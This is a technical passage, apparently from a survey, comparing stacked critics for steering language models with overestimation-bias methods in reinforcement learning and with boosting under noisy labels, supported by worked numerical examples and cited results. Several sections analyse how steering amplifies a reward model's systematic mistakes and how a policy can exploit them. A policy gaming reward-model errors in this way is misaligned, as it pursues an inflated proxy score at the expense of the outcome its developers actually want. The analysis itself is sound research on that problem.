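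A second critic could also score the winner in the best-of-16 example. If its errors were independent of the first critic's, its average score for the winner would be 1.25, the same as the reward model's. If the two critics' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be 1.87, and half of the bias would remain.

Experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that this independence matters in practice. The usual deep-learning version, Double DQN, trains only one network and uses an older copy of it as the second value function. Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained two value functions that supplied each other's targets, and tested them on 57 Atari games with five runs per game. With two separate networks, overestimation mostly disappeared and often turned into underestimation. When the two value functions shared all but their last layer, they overestimated only slightly less than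 Double DQN. This comparison is somewhat confounded because the shared layers in effect train on larger batches.

Both versions scored higher than Double DQN overall. The version with shared layers had the better median score, even though its estimates were more biased. The errors of critics in a stack are probably correlated too, so one critic is a poor check on another. The reward model is a better check on critic error because it provides the target.

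### The lowest of several critics

Another defence is to train several critics and use the lowest of their estimates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as deliberate pessimism. Underestimates may slow learning, but overestimates can lead the policy to pursue actions that only appear to have high value.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, introduce REDQ, which trains ten critics and computes each target from the lower estimate of two picked at random. They prove that the target's expected bias depends on how many critics the minimum is taken over, not on the total number. If the minimum is taken over only one critic, the bias is never negative. Including more critics in the minimum lowers the bias, eventually below zero, while enlarging the whole ensemble reduces only the variance of the ensemble's average estimate.

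Chen and colleagues tested REDQ on four simulated robots, with 20 training updates for every step of experience. On the two hardest robots, averaging all the critics worked better than taking the usual minimum of two, and REDQ, which combines both ideas, learned faster than either. They attribute this to how even the bias was across actions, since a bias that varies between actions can do more harm than a large one that is the same for all of them.

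Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, object that taking the minimum of several critics' estimates ignores all but one of them and can be adjusted only by adding or removing a whole critic. In their method, five critics each predict 25 possible returns. The method pools all 125, drops the highest (typically about 8%) and averages the rest to form the training target. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, this improved on the previous best result by 25%. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the best number to drop differs between tasks.

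These methods are still in use. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) reports that taking the minimum of two critics was crucial for stable training, even though its critics predict whole distributions of returns. But less overestimation doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) applied an automatic check for runaway critic values to training runs on a simulated walking robot. The check flagged 17 of 32 ordinary runs and none of the 32 runs whose critics used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Yet among the pairs in which it flagged neither run, the normalised version ended with about a third of the ordinary version's return.

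For a stack, the most important limit follows from an identity in *RE-SAC* (2026):

lowest estimate = average estimate − disagreement.

For two critics, the disagreement term is half the gap between their value estimates. A reward error that every critic has learned creates no gap, so taking the minimum does not correct for it.

The table applies each rule to the best-of-16 example, assuming the critics' errors are independent.

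| How the developer picks the winner | Predicted score | Reward-model score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| Average of two critics | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| Lower of two critics | 1.71 | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| Average of four critics | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Lowest of four critics | 1.10 | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| Reward model itself | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.88 |

Taking the lower of two critics' predictions gives a value closer to the reward model's score than averaging them does, but averaging picks slightly better winners. With four critics, the minimum is too low. A developer who can score the winner with the reward model has little need for an accurate prediction, so averaging seems better when all the critics are equally reliable everywhere.

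### Responses that a critic wrongly rates low

Selection supplies the data needed to correct an overestimate, as happened with "Picture". Van Hasselt likewise observes that Q-learning chooses overestimated actions more often, which can reduce the overestimation. Selection supplies less data about underestimated options, so those errors are less likely to be corrected.

In the sky example, π_0 opens with "Sunlight" 20% of the time, and this opening's true value, in proxy reward, is 2. Suppose the first critic mistakenly assigns it −4. With β = 2, the steered policy uses it in about one response in 56,000. A second round of 1,000 responses would almost certainly contain no response with this opening, so the second critic's training data would contain no evidence of the error.

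The standard convergence proofs for Q-learning rule out this problem by assuming that the learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often (Schmitt-Förster and Sutter, 2024, *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging*). Exponential steering technically meets this assumption because it never reduces a probability to zero, but a developer who samples a few thousand responses is unlikely to see one with a probability of one in 56,000. Pessimistic rules can make the problem worse. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) cites work linking the minimum of two critics to too little exploration. If a stack takes the lowest score across all its rounds, later rounds can't raise a score that was mistakenly low.

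A smaller mistake is easier to correct, but how quickly the policy recovers depends on the type of stack. Suppose the first critic rates "Sunlight" at −1 instead, so that about seven of the next 1,000 responses use it. Suppose also that these are enough for the second critic and all later ones to learn the right value. A replacing stack discards the first critic, so the probability of "Sunlight" immediately rises to its proper level of 75%. A summed stack keeps the first critic's score in the exponent, so the probability rises more slowly, to 5% with two critics, 29% with three and 75% with four.

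One remedy is to include some responses from π_0 in every round. If π_0 writes a tenth of the responses, about 20 in every 1,000 will open with "Sunlight" regardless of what the critics predict. But their scores reflect how well π_0 continues from that opening, and the steered policy may do much better. Developers can avoid this problem by having π_0 write only the beginning and the steered policy write the rest.

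Q♯ does the reverse, because its critic has to learn what π_0 achieves. Zhou and colleagues prove convergence for a version that also inserts one random token at the switch between the two policies, so that the algorithm sometimes tries even tokens with very low ratings. The practical version omits this step.

Keeping the data from earlier rounds is another way to preserve examples of responses that the steered policy no longer produces. In Q♯ this is safe because the correct target never changes. In a replacing or summed stack, old scores for partial responses go out of date, as old critics do, but old scores for complete responses remain valid as long as the reward model stays the same.

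There is little direct evidence on how much these remedies help language-model critics. The ablations of Q♯ don't include a version that discards old data. The most relevant result may be Liu and colleagues' safety experiment, in which the critic trained on the uncensored model's responses did better. They credit the variety of those responses. But without steering, about 35% of the uncensored model's responses on the test prompts were unsafe, compared with 7% for the safety-trained model, so its critic probably also saw many more unsafe examples. The test was small, so it is weak evidence for either explanation, but both give developers a reason to keep bad responses in the training data.

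## How boosting fits noisy labels

Steering fills a stack's training data with responses that earlier critics rated highly. Boosting also shifts its training data from round to round, but towards the examples that earlier predictors got wrong. Some of those examples are hard, and others are mislabeled. Ordinary boosters don't distinguish between the two, so they give both more and more weight.

### AdaBoost step by step

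AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, is the best-known boosting algorithm. It learns to sort examples into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It needs a weak learner, which is any method that returns a simple classifier somewhat better than chance. A common choice is a decision tree that asks only one question. AdaBoost then works as follows:

1. Give each of the n training examples a weight of 1/n.
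2. Have the weak learner find a classifier h with a small weighted error, err, which is the total weight of the examples that h gets wrong.
3. Give h a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − err)/err).
4. Multiply the weight of every example that h got wrong by e^α and the weight of every other example by e^(−α). Then rescale the weights to sum to 1.
5. Return to step 2, or stop and classify each x by the sign of F(x), the sum of all the classifiers' outputs multiplied by their votes.

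A classifier with a weighted error of 0.2 gets a vote of 0.69, one with an error of 0.4 gets 0.20, and one with an error of 0.5 gets 0.

AdaBoost chooses α to minimise the sum of exp(−margin) over all examples. An example's margin is y · F(x), where y is its label. The margin is positive when the vote is right and large when the vote is also lopsided. Adding a classifier with vote α multiplies the sum by (1 − err) · e^(−α) + err · e^α. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(2α) = (1 − err)/err, and solving for α gives the vote in step 3. Each example's weight is its share of the sum.

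With this vote, the examples that the newest classifier got wrong end up with exactly half the total weight. The same classifier would now do no better than a coin toss, so the weak learner has to find a different one.

### How a wrong label gains weight

If an example is mislabelled and the first few classifiers all predict its true label, AdaBoost counts each prediction as a mistake. In every round, the example's weight grows by a factor of e^(2α), or (1 − err)/err, relative to an example whose given label the classifier matched. With a weighted error of 0.2, this factor is 4, so after five such rounds the total factor is 4⁵, or 1,024. In a training set of 10,000, the mislabelled example goes from 0.01% of the total weight to about 1%, while an example whose given label every classifier matched falls to about 0.001%.

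This can't go on for long if there are many wrong labels. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong and the classifiers keep contradicting all of them while keeping a weighted error of 0.2. The combined weight of the mislabelled examples rises to 2.5% after one round, then to 6.3%, 15.6% and 39% over the next three. In the fifth round, a classifier that contradicts every wrong label has a weighted error of at least 39%. The weak learner can now get a lower error by reproducing some of the wrong labels, and those classifiers enter the final vote.

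LogitBoost is similar to AdaBoost but minimises the sum of ln(1 + exp(−margin)), so its weights level off for examples with very negative margins. With the same votes as in the five-round example, the mislabelled example would get 32 times the weight of the easy one, rather than 1,024 times.

### Boosting and bagging with wrong labels

Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, tested how much this matters in practice by comparing AdaBoost with two methods that don't reweight examples. Bagging trains each tree on a random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, and combines their predictions by vote. Randomisation trains every tree on the full set but picks each split at random from the 20 best candidates. All three methods used the C4.5 tree-learning program, with up to 100 trees for AdaBoost and 200 for each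 of the others.

On 33 standard datasets without added noise, AdaBoost did best. It was significantly more accurate than a single tree on 17 datasets and never significantly worse. It beat bagging on eight and lost to it on one. Dietterich then randomly changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels in nine datasets on which the methods had differed. The table gives AdaBoost's significant wins, losses and ties.

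| Wrong labels added | Against a single tree | Against bagging | Against randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 | 1–5–3 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 | 0–5–4 |

At 20% noise, 100 boosted trees were usually worse than one tree. Bagging beat the single tree four times on the clean data and seven times at 20% noise. Dietterich warns that his significance test finds differences somewhat too easily, but that can hardly explain such a complete reversal in boosting's results.

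He also tracked the weights on one dataset, in which 560 of 2,800 training labels (20%) were wrong. The mislabelled examples soon had about half of the total weight. At that point, a classifier that matched every true label would have a weighted error of 50%, so AdaBoost would give it no vote. The individual trees had error rates of around 45%, close to random guessing.

Dietterich suggests that bagging handles wrong labels better because each random sample leaves out about 37% of the examples, so more than a third of the trees never train on any given wrong label. He considers this explanation harder to verify than the one for AdaBoost, which the weights support directly.

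### Four examples that defeat AdaBoost

Learning is still possible in principle when label errors are random. If a fraction η of labels are flipped at random and a classifier is truly wrong on a fraction E of examples, it disagrees with a fraction η + (1 − 2η)E of the noisy labels. At 10% noise, a perfect classifier disagrees with 10% of them and a classifier with 20% true error disagrees with 26%. Minimising the number of disagreements therefore still works, given enough data (Diochnos, 2026, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*). But finding the linear combination of classifiers with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general. AdaBoost and LogitBoost avoid this problem by minimising a smooth convex function of the margins.

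Long and Servedio (2008), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that this substitution can be disastrous. Their theorem covers boosters that minimise the sum of φ(margin), where the function φ

- is convex and never increases,
- has a continuous derivative that is negative at zero, and
- approaches zero as the margin grows.

AdaBoost's exp(−margin) and LogitBoost's logarithmic loss are both convex potential functions. For every such function and every noise rate between 0 and 50%, there is a dataset that the booster learns perfectly from clean labels. When it trains on labels with noise at that rate, it gets half of the same examples wrong.

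The dataset has four examples, each with two features and a true label of +1. The number γ is small and depends on φ and the noise rate.

| Example | Features | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Puller | (γ, 5γ) | 1 |
| Penaliser | (γ, −γ) | 2 |

The two features are the weak classifiers, so F(x) = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. Putting all the weight on the first feature classifies everything correctly, because x₁ is always positive. With clean labels, AdaBoost can keep raising α₁, which increases all four margins.

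Now suppose that each label is wrong 10% of the time. For each example, the average of exp(−margin) is lowest when F(x) is ½ ln 9, or about 1.1. Above that, increasing F(x) reduces the terms for the nine correct labels in ten, but increases the term for the wrong one by more than it saves. For the large-margin example, F(x) equals α₁, so α₁ should be near 1.1. But if γ is 0.05, the first feature then contributes only about 0.055 to F(x) for the other three examples. Raising their F(x) to 1.1 with that feature alone would require an α₁ of about 22. Each wrongly labelled copy of the large-margin example would then add more than three billion (e²²) to the sum.

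Raising α₂ adds much less loss on the other examples, since it doesn't affect the large-margin example. Each unit of α₂ adds 0.25 to F(x) for the puller and subtracts 0.05 for each penaliser. The booster raises α₂ too far. The sum reaches its minimum at α₁ ≈ 1.27 and α₂ ≈ 2.01, where F(x) is 0.57 for the puller and −0.04 for each penaliser. Because F(x) is negative for both penalisers, half of the four examples are misclassified.

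The usual remedies for overfitting, such as stopping after a fixed number of rounds, don't help here. Long and Servedio rotate the dataset so that the minimum lies exactly along one feature. The booster then reaches the minimum in the first round, so stopping earlier would not have been better.

The longer 2010 version of the paper also rules out a fixed limit on the total size of the votes as a remedy. It uses a different dataset, in which γ is so small that the limit keeps every margin close to zero. Over that range φ is almost a straight line, so the booster gains as much from enlarging a positive margin as from correcting a negative one. It gives one feature all the vote weight the limit allows and gets nearly half of the examples wrong.

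Long and Servedio also ran an experiment with ordinary yes-or-no classifiers. They generated 100 datasets of 4,000 examples with 21 binary features and flipped 10% of the labels. A simple majority vote of the features would have matched every true label. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, a variant whose φ grows less steeply for negative margins. The less steep φ reduced the error but left most of it.

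### Linear rules and trees

*Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023) attributes the failure in this theorem to the linear rule. Many later papers had cited the theorem as proof that noise defeats all boosters with a convex loss. At 10% noise, each of the four examples is labeled +1 with probability 0.9, so the ideal F(x) is 1.1 for all of them, which would classify them all correctly. But no linear rule α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ gives all three kinds of example the same value.

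A decision tree can do this without any splits, by giving every example the same prediction. In an earlier version of the paper, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), Mansour and colleagues introduced ModaBoost, which boosts linear rules, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other models with the same convex losses. They tested it on Long and Servedio's dataset with four losses. Trees and nearest neighbours always reached the best possible prediction, while linear rules fell to 50% accuracy once γ was small enough.

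Adding a constant to the linear rule would also solve the four-example dataset, because all its true labels are the same. The constant wouldn't help in the 21-feature experiment, where half the labels are positive, half are negative, and the two classes mirror each other.

The reply is convincing about this dataset, and Long and Servedio had noted that their proof depends on restricting the booster to linear rules. But it doesn't explain Dietterich's results, since his AdaBoost combined full decision trees and still failed. Mansour and colleagues assume that the learner sees the whole domain, so that every example appears many times and about 90% of its copies have the right label. In Dietterich's datasets, an example typically appeared only once, so a flexible tree could isolate a mislabelled example and memorise its label. Boosting can therefore fail either because the model is too rigid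 to express the right probabilities or because a flexible model has too little data to estimate them.

### Boosters that give up on some examples

Freund's own answer to noisy labels was to abandon convexity. With a convex φ, the cost of a mistake keeps growing as its margin becomes more negative. Freund's later algorithms, BrownBoost and RobustBoost, use functions that level off at 1, so that a hopeless example costs no more than an ordinary mistake. BrownBoost's function is

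Φ(s, t) = ½ · (1 − erf[(s + 2√β · (1 − t)) / √(2(1 − t))]),

where s is the margin, β is a parameter tied to the share of examples the booster may get wrong, and erf is the error function from statistics. The variable t is a clock that runs from 0 to 1 during training. As t approaches 1, Φ turns into a step that counts mistakes.

An example's weight is the steepness of this curve at its margin. In BrownBoost, the weight follows a bell curve centred at −2√β · (1 − t), with a variance of 1 − t. If β = 1 and t = 0.75, an example with a margin of −0.5 is at the peak, and one with a margin of −2 has a ninetieth of that weight. AdaBoost would give the second example 4.5 times the weight of the first. BrownBoost thus focuses on examples that it may still get right and gradually ignores those that nearly all its classifiers contradict.

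*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) compares these algorithms on data modelled on Long and Servedio's experiment, with 1,600 training examples and 200 rounds. The table shows error rates on new examples, measured against the true labels.

| Wrong labels | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
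| 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |

These data were designed to make convex boosters fail. In an easier version, with the classes further apart, AdaBoost's error at 30% noise was only 12%, against 4% for BrownBoost. On real satellite images the gap was much smaller. With the larger training set and 20% noise, the chance that a random positive example scored above a random negative one was 96.8% for AdaBoost and 97.5% for BrownBoost. Without added noise, AdaBoost did better, at 98.3% against 97.7%.

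Giving up on examples also requires estimating how many to give up on. When 10% of the labels were wrong, RobustBoost with a target error of 12% learned the training examples' true labels perfectly. With a target of 8%, it got 40% of those labels wrong because it kept trying to fit labels it should have ignored. The noise rate is seldom known in advance, so Cheamanunkul and colleagues start with a target of zero and raise it slightly whenever training stalls. The results in the table use this method.

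### Boosting with squared error

Squared error, the usual loss for critics, is convex, but Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't cover it. For labels of ±1 it equals (1 − margin)², which rises again once the margin exceeds 1. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) notes that, given enough data, uniform random noise doesn't change which classifier minimises this loss. Flipping a fraction η of labels multiplies the average label of every example by 1 − 2η. A least-squares fit is linear in the labels, so its votes all shrink by that factor and keep their signs.

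However, a fit can be unaffected by noise and still be inaccurate. On the four-example dataset with γ = 0.05, a least-squares fit to clean labels gives α₁ = 1.13 and α₂ = 2.10. With 10% noise, they are 0.90 and 1.68. Both fits misclassify the penalisers, so the noise does no harm here only because the clean fit was already wrong.

Squared-error boosting for regression works like a residual stack of critics. It fits a weak learner to the residuals (the labels minus the current predictions) and adds the result to the predictions. In *Boosting with the L2-Loss*, Bühlmann and Yu (2002) worked out exactly how repeating this step affects label noise.

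The analysis covers learners whose predictions are linear in the labels, such as smoothing splines, which fit a smooth curve to the data. If such a learner is symmetric, one can split the n labels into n patterns, or directions, that the learner treats independently. It reproduces a fraction λ_i of the labels' component in direction i, where λ_i is an eigenvalue of the learner. For a smoothing spline, λ_i is close to 1 for a broad trend and close to 0 for rapid wiggles.

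The first fit leaves a fraction 1 − λ_i of the pattern as residual. The next fit captures a fraction λ_i of that, and so on. After the first fit and m further rounds, the residual is (1 − λ_i)^(m+1) of the original. Suppose the labels are the truth plus independent noise with variance σ², and let μ_i be the size of the true pattern. The expected squared error of the prediction in direction i is then

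(1 − λ_i)^(2m+2) · μ_i² + σ² · (1 − (1 − λ_i)^(m+1))².

The first term is the squared bias, the part of the truth that boosting hasn't yet recovered. The second is the variance, which comes from noise that boosting has copied into its predictions. As m grows, the bias vanishes, the variance approaches σ², and the predictions converge to the noisy training labels.

The table applies the formula to one strong and one weak direction, with σ = 1. In the strong direction, λ is 0.5 and μ is 3, so the learner picks up the pattern quickly and the pattern is much larger than the noise. In the weak direction, λ is 0.05 and μ is 0.3, so the labels there are mostly noise.

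| Number of fits (m + 1) | Error in strong direction | Error in weak direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.500 | 0.084 | 2.584 |
| 2 | 1.125 | 0.083 | 1.208 |
| 3 | 0.906 | 0.087 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.947 | 0.105 | 1.052 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.193 | 1.191 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 1.853 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

The total is lowest after three fits. By then boosting has recovered seven eighths of the strong pattern but only 14% of the noise in the weak direction. Later rounds mainly add noise in the weak direction because there is almost nothing left to fit in the strong one. Ignoring the weak direction would add only 0.09 to the total, while fitting it completely adds 1. Early stopping works here because the learner fits the important pattern first. If λ were large in the direction that is mostly noise and small in the other, boosting would fit the noise before the signal,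 and stopping early would help much less.

The error in the table also grows slowly, rising by only a fifth between three fits and ten. The variance added by each extra round shrinks exponentially, which Bühlmann and Yu offer as a partial explanation for boosting's reputation for resisting overfitting. They still advise against boosting indefinitely and recommend choosing the stopping point with a test set or cross-validation. Independent noise in the test labels isn't a problem for that choice, since it adds the same amount to the expected error after every round.

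Repeated fitting also helps only if the learner is weak. If every λ is either 0 or 1, as in ordinary linear regression on fixed features, the first fit leaves nothing in the residual that the learner can represent, so further rounds change nothing.

*Optimization by Gradient Boosting* (Biau and Cadre, 2017) studies an alternative to early stopping in which boosting runs forever but the loss includes a penalty on the squared size of the predictions. In the two-direction example, this penalty eventually shrinks both directions by the same proportion, whatever their λ. The lowest total error it can achieve is 1.64, compared with 2.00 for unlimited boosting without the penalty and 0.99 for stopping after three fits.

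### Recent results

Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved the defences against random label errors. Mazuelas and Álvarez's method, RMBoost, minimises a worst-case error rate instead of a function of the margins on the training data. This is the highest error rate across all distributions of examples on which the weak classifiers would perform about as they do in the training data. The optimisation keeps every margin between −½ and ½, so no single example can dominate. Their guarantees hold for finite training sets and any pattern of wrong labels, though the bound gets worse as the share of wrong labels rises.

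They tested RMBoost on eight common datasets, with and without 10% random noise. These are the error rates averaged over the eight:

| Method | Original labels | 10% wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3% | 22.3% |
| LogitBoost | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| XGBoost with squared error | 21.4% | 23.3% |
| RMBoost | 17.9% | 19.7% |

Squared error was about as resistant to noise as RMBoost. Its error rate rose by roughly two points, but from a higher starting level. AdaBoost's error rate rose by about four points, a noticeable increase but far smaller than in Long and Servedio's constructed data.

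Agnostic boosting makes no assumption about how the labels arise. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2025) greatly reduced the amount of data it needs. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026) gives the first algorithm that needs close to the minimum amount of data and also runs in polynomial time when the problem's other parameters are fixed. These guarantees compare the booster with the classifier that best matches the labels, which will itself be wrong if the labels are consistently wrong.

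*ITBoost* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish mislabeled examples from hard ones by recording whether each example's residual is positive or negative in each round. It gives less weight to examples whose signs flip irregularly. The reported accuracy warrants caution because the gains are very large even without added noise. On one dataset it reached 91.7%, while none of the seven competing methods exceeded 80.6%.

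Random label errors may produce erratic residuals, but systematic errors produce steady ones, just as hard examples with correct labels do. Su and colleagues conclude that no method can separate the two from the training data alone, without clean validation data or some other outside supervision. This limitation matters more here because a reward model's mistakes are systematic in this sense. Choosing a stopping point on held-out data doesn't solve the problem if the same labeller scored those data, because they contain the same mistakes.

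## Where stacked critics behave like boosting and where they do not

A stack of critics differs from AdaBoost in several ways. One is that a reward model's mistakes are mostly systematic, whereas the best-known results on boosting with noisy labels concern random errors. How similar the two are depends on which examples gain weight, what kinds of errors the labels contain, what each new predictor fits, and how the developer uses the sum.

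### Which examples gain weight

AdaBoost keeps adding weight to a mislabelled example as long as its classifiers predict the true label, and reduces that weight once they start predicting the wrong label the example was given.

Steering works in the opposite way to boosting, because it makes an overrated response more common when the critics also score it too highly. In a summed stack this happens again every round, even if the critics learn the reward model's mistake perfectly. Steering also makes underrated responses rarer, while AdaBoost would give extra weight to errors in both directions.

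A developer could make a stack more like AdaBoost by training each critic mainly on responses whose scores the earlier critics predicted badly. *GB-DQN* does something similar, favouring recent experience and experience with large prediction errors. For a language model, critics trained this way would probably learn the reward model's unusual mistakes faster, such as the high score for an invented quotation, because those scores are the hardest to predict at first.

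### Errors that a better fit copies

A flexible model can fit random label errors only by memorising individual examples, which does not help it predict new ones. But a reward model that overrates length does so for every long response, so a critic that learns this rule better predicts the reward model's scores for new responses.

Suppose label error has a variance of 1. If the errors are random, a critic that has learned only gold reward has a squared error of 1 on new labels, and one that has also memorised a random error for each response has a squared error of 2. If the errors follow a rule that the critic can learn, learning it reduces the squared error on new labels from 1 to 0. A critic that fits the errors therefore scores worse on held-out labels when the errors are random, but better when they are systematic.

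Some of a reward model's mistakes may be too irregular for a critic to predict, even though the reward model repeats them whenever it scores the same response. The critic can't distinguish these from random noise, so a stack may partly filter them out. The remaining mistakes follow simple patterns, and a policy can exploit those most easily.

### Residuals and sums

Only a residual stack trains each critic on what the earlier ones missed, as boosting does. Stacks also differ in scale sensitivity. AdaBoost classifies by the sign of its summed votes, so doubling them all changes no classification. But steering exponentiates the critics' summed scores, so if they favour one response over another by a factor of 10, doubling the scores raises the factor to 100. The Long–Servedio theorem doesn't carry over to stacks because it concerns the sign of a sum and excludes squared error.

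A residual stack trained with squared error is therefore the closest relative of boosting.

### Value functions built from residuals

Reinforcement learning researchers have built value functions this way for about a decade. *Exploratory Gradient Boosting for Reinforcement Learning in Complex Domains* starts with an estimate of zero everywhere. After each episode, it calculates for every action taken

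residual = reward + γ · (highest estimated value among the next actions) − current estimate.

It fits a small regression tree to these residuals and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the estimate. The fraction starts at 0.15 and falls to about 0.007 by episode 500.

The method did well in a 6-by-6 Minecraft maze, where the program saw only images and an occupancy map of adjacent blocks. The best possible total reward was about −31. After 100 episodes with the boosted estimate, the program earned −34 using a rule for trying neglected actions and −83 using ordinary random exploration. With the best competing method, it earned about −120. These are averages over only five trials, and the paper proves no theorem.

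Tosatto, Pirotta and colleagues (2017), in *Boosted Fitted Q-Iteration*, supplied a theory for learning from recorded data. Let χ be the largest fraction of any residual, measured by its size, that the regression method can leave unfitted. They prove that

distance to the best value function after a round ≤ (L + (1 + L)χ) · distance before it.

L is the discount factor γ multiplied by a number that measures how poorly the data cover the situations that may come next. The estimate converges if L is below 1 and χ is below (1 − L)/(1 + L). With L = 0.9, each fit may miss only about 5% of the residual. The limit is strict because each round changes the estimated value of the next actions, and hence the targets for the current ones.

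When a critic learns the scores of finished responses from a fixed policy, its target doesn't move, so L is zero. This is ordinary boosting, which converges for any χ below 1. Even a critic that captures only a tenth of the residual each round will eventually learn the whole score, including the reward model's mistakes.

Tosatto and colleagues also show that the sampling error in each fit depends on the size of the residuals, so smaller residuals need less data. In a pendulum swing-up task, adding a five-neuron network in each of 20 rounds worked better than refitting one 100-neuron network every round, which overfitted. In a bicycle-balancing task, boosting helped with depth-limited trees but made little difference with neural networks that were already flexible enough.

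*Krylov-Bellman boosting* (2022) turns each estimated residual into a new feature and then refits the weights of all the features together. Its convergence guarantee is better than that of fitted value iteration, the standard method, but still depends on how accurately each round estimates the residual.

*Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal, 2025) scaled boosting up by using one set of trees for both the policy and its critic. The method beat neural networks on grid-world tasks with clearly defined features, but did worse on most Atari games when the input was the console's raw memory. The trees correct a single estimate for the critic, as in a residual stack. When actions are discrete, though, they keep adding to the policy's exponent as long as some actions do better than expected, which is closer to a summed stack.

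### What the GB-DQN theorem guarantees

*GB-DQN* applies residual fitting to deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks trained by Q-learning. It is designed for environments that change. When the environment changes, the method freezes the existing networks and trains a new one on their residuals. It then adds the new network's output h, multiplied by

α = (sum of residual · h) / (sum of h²).

This multiplier minimizes the sum of squared residuals. By the first theorem, the sum falls by (sum of residual · h)² / (sum of h²). For example, if two residuals are 2 and 1 and the new network outputs 1 for both, α is 1.5. The residuals become 0.5 and −0.5, and the sum of their squares falls from 5 to 0.5. The sum of squares falls whenever the new network's outputs are correlated with the residuals, meaning that the sum of residual · h isn't zero.

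This theorem assumes the targets are fixed, but they depend on the estimate and change when the new network is added to it. Suppose the learner always values the next situation at twice the current one, the reward is zero and γ is 0.9. An estimate of 1 then has a target of 1.8. Adding 0.8 raises the estimate to that target, but the target itself rises to 3.24, so the residual grows from 0.8 to 1.44.

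According to another theorem, the residuals vanish in the long run if every round reduces them and the networks can approximate any function. The published proof is a sketch, and it has a gap because an error can fall every round and still level off above zero.

Even a complete proof would not address reward error, because the method calculates every residual from the reward it receives. If that reward comes from a reward model, a residual of zero means that the critics have learned the value of r̂ exactly. Suppose a response has a gold reward of 0, the reward model gives it 2, and the first critic happens to predict 0.5. The next critic then fits a residual of 1.5, which moves the estimate away from the gold reward.

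The experiments are also weak evidence for the method. Each run changed gravity, mass or other physical properties at set points during training and added three networks. The table gives average final returns and standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | Ordinary DQN | With residual networks |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −154.8 ± 85.6 | −140.2 ± 88.5 |
| MountainCar | −176.3 ± 9.4 | −173.7 ± 17.5 |
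| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 19.9 ± 40.0 | 20.2 ± 32.6 |

The residual networks did better on all three tasks, but the gains were much smaller than the standard deviations. The runs also tested adaptation to new physics, which differs from adding critics for a fixed reward.

### One overrated response in two stacks

The sky example shows how the choice of stack affects a reward model's mistake. The base policy opens with "Sunlight" 20% of the time, and the reward model gives this opening a score of 2, although its gold reward is 0.

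Suppose β = 1 and each critic in the residual stack learns half of the remaining residual. For "Sunlight", which has a target of 2, the first three critics learn 1, 0.5 and 0.25. In the summed stack, the critics are exact, so each gives "Sunlight" a score of 2.

| Round | Residual: total score for "Sunlight" | Share of responses | Gold reward | Summed: total score for "Sunlight" | Share of responses | Gold reward |
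|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 35% | 0.41 | 2 | 50% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 43% | 0.44 | 4 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 46% | 0.43 | 6 | 89% | 0.11 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 50% | 0.42 | no limit | 100% | 0 |

The residual stack's total converges to the reward model's mistaken score, while the summed stack adds the mistake again each round. Weaker critics would only slow that growth. If each one learned half of the full score, the totals would be 1, 2 and 3, and would still grow without limit.

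So the residual stack resembles boosting in that it gradually fits the wrong labels, but the harm has a ceiling.

### When noisy rewards only slow learning

Research on verifiable rewards tests how much the type of error matters. In this kind of training, a program scores each response as right or wrong, for example by running unit tests on code, and the score replaces the reward model's. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked what happens when the program makes mistakes. They summarise its accuracy as

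J = (share of right answers it accepts) − (share of wrong answers it accepts).

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that prefers wrong answers. It is also the average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. In a simplified model of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a training method that compares several responses to the same prompt, the share p of wrong answers changes at a rate of

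−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers therefore become rarer if J is positive and more common if it is negative. At J = 0 there is no systematic change. When J is 0.5, learning takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect verifier.

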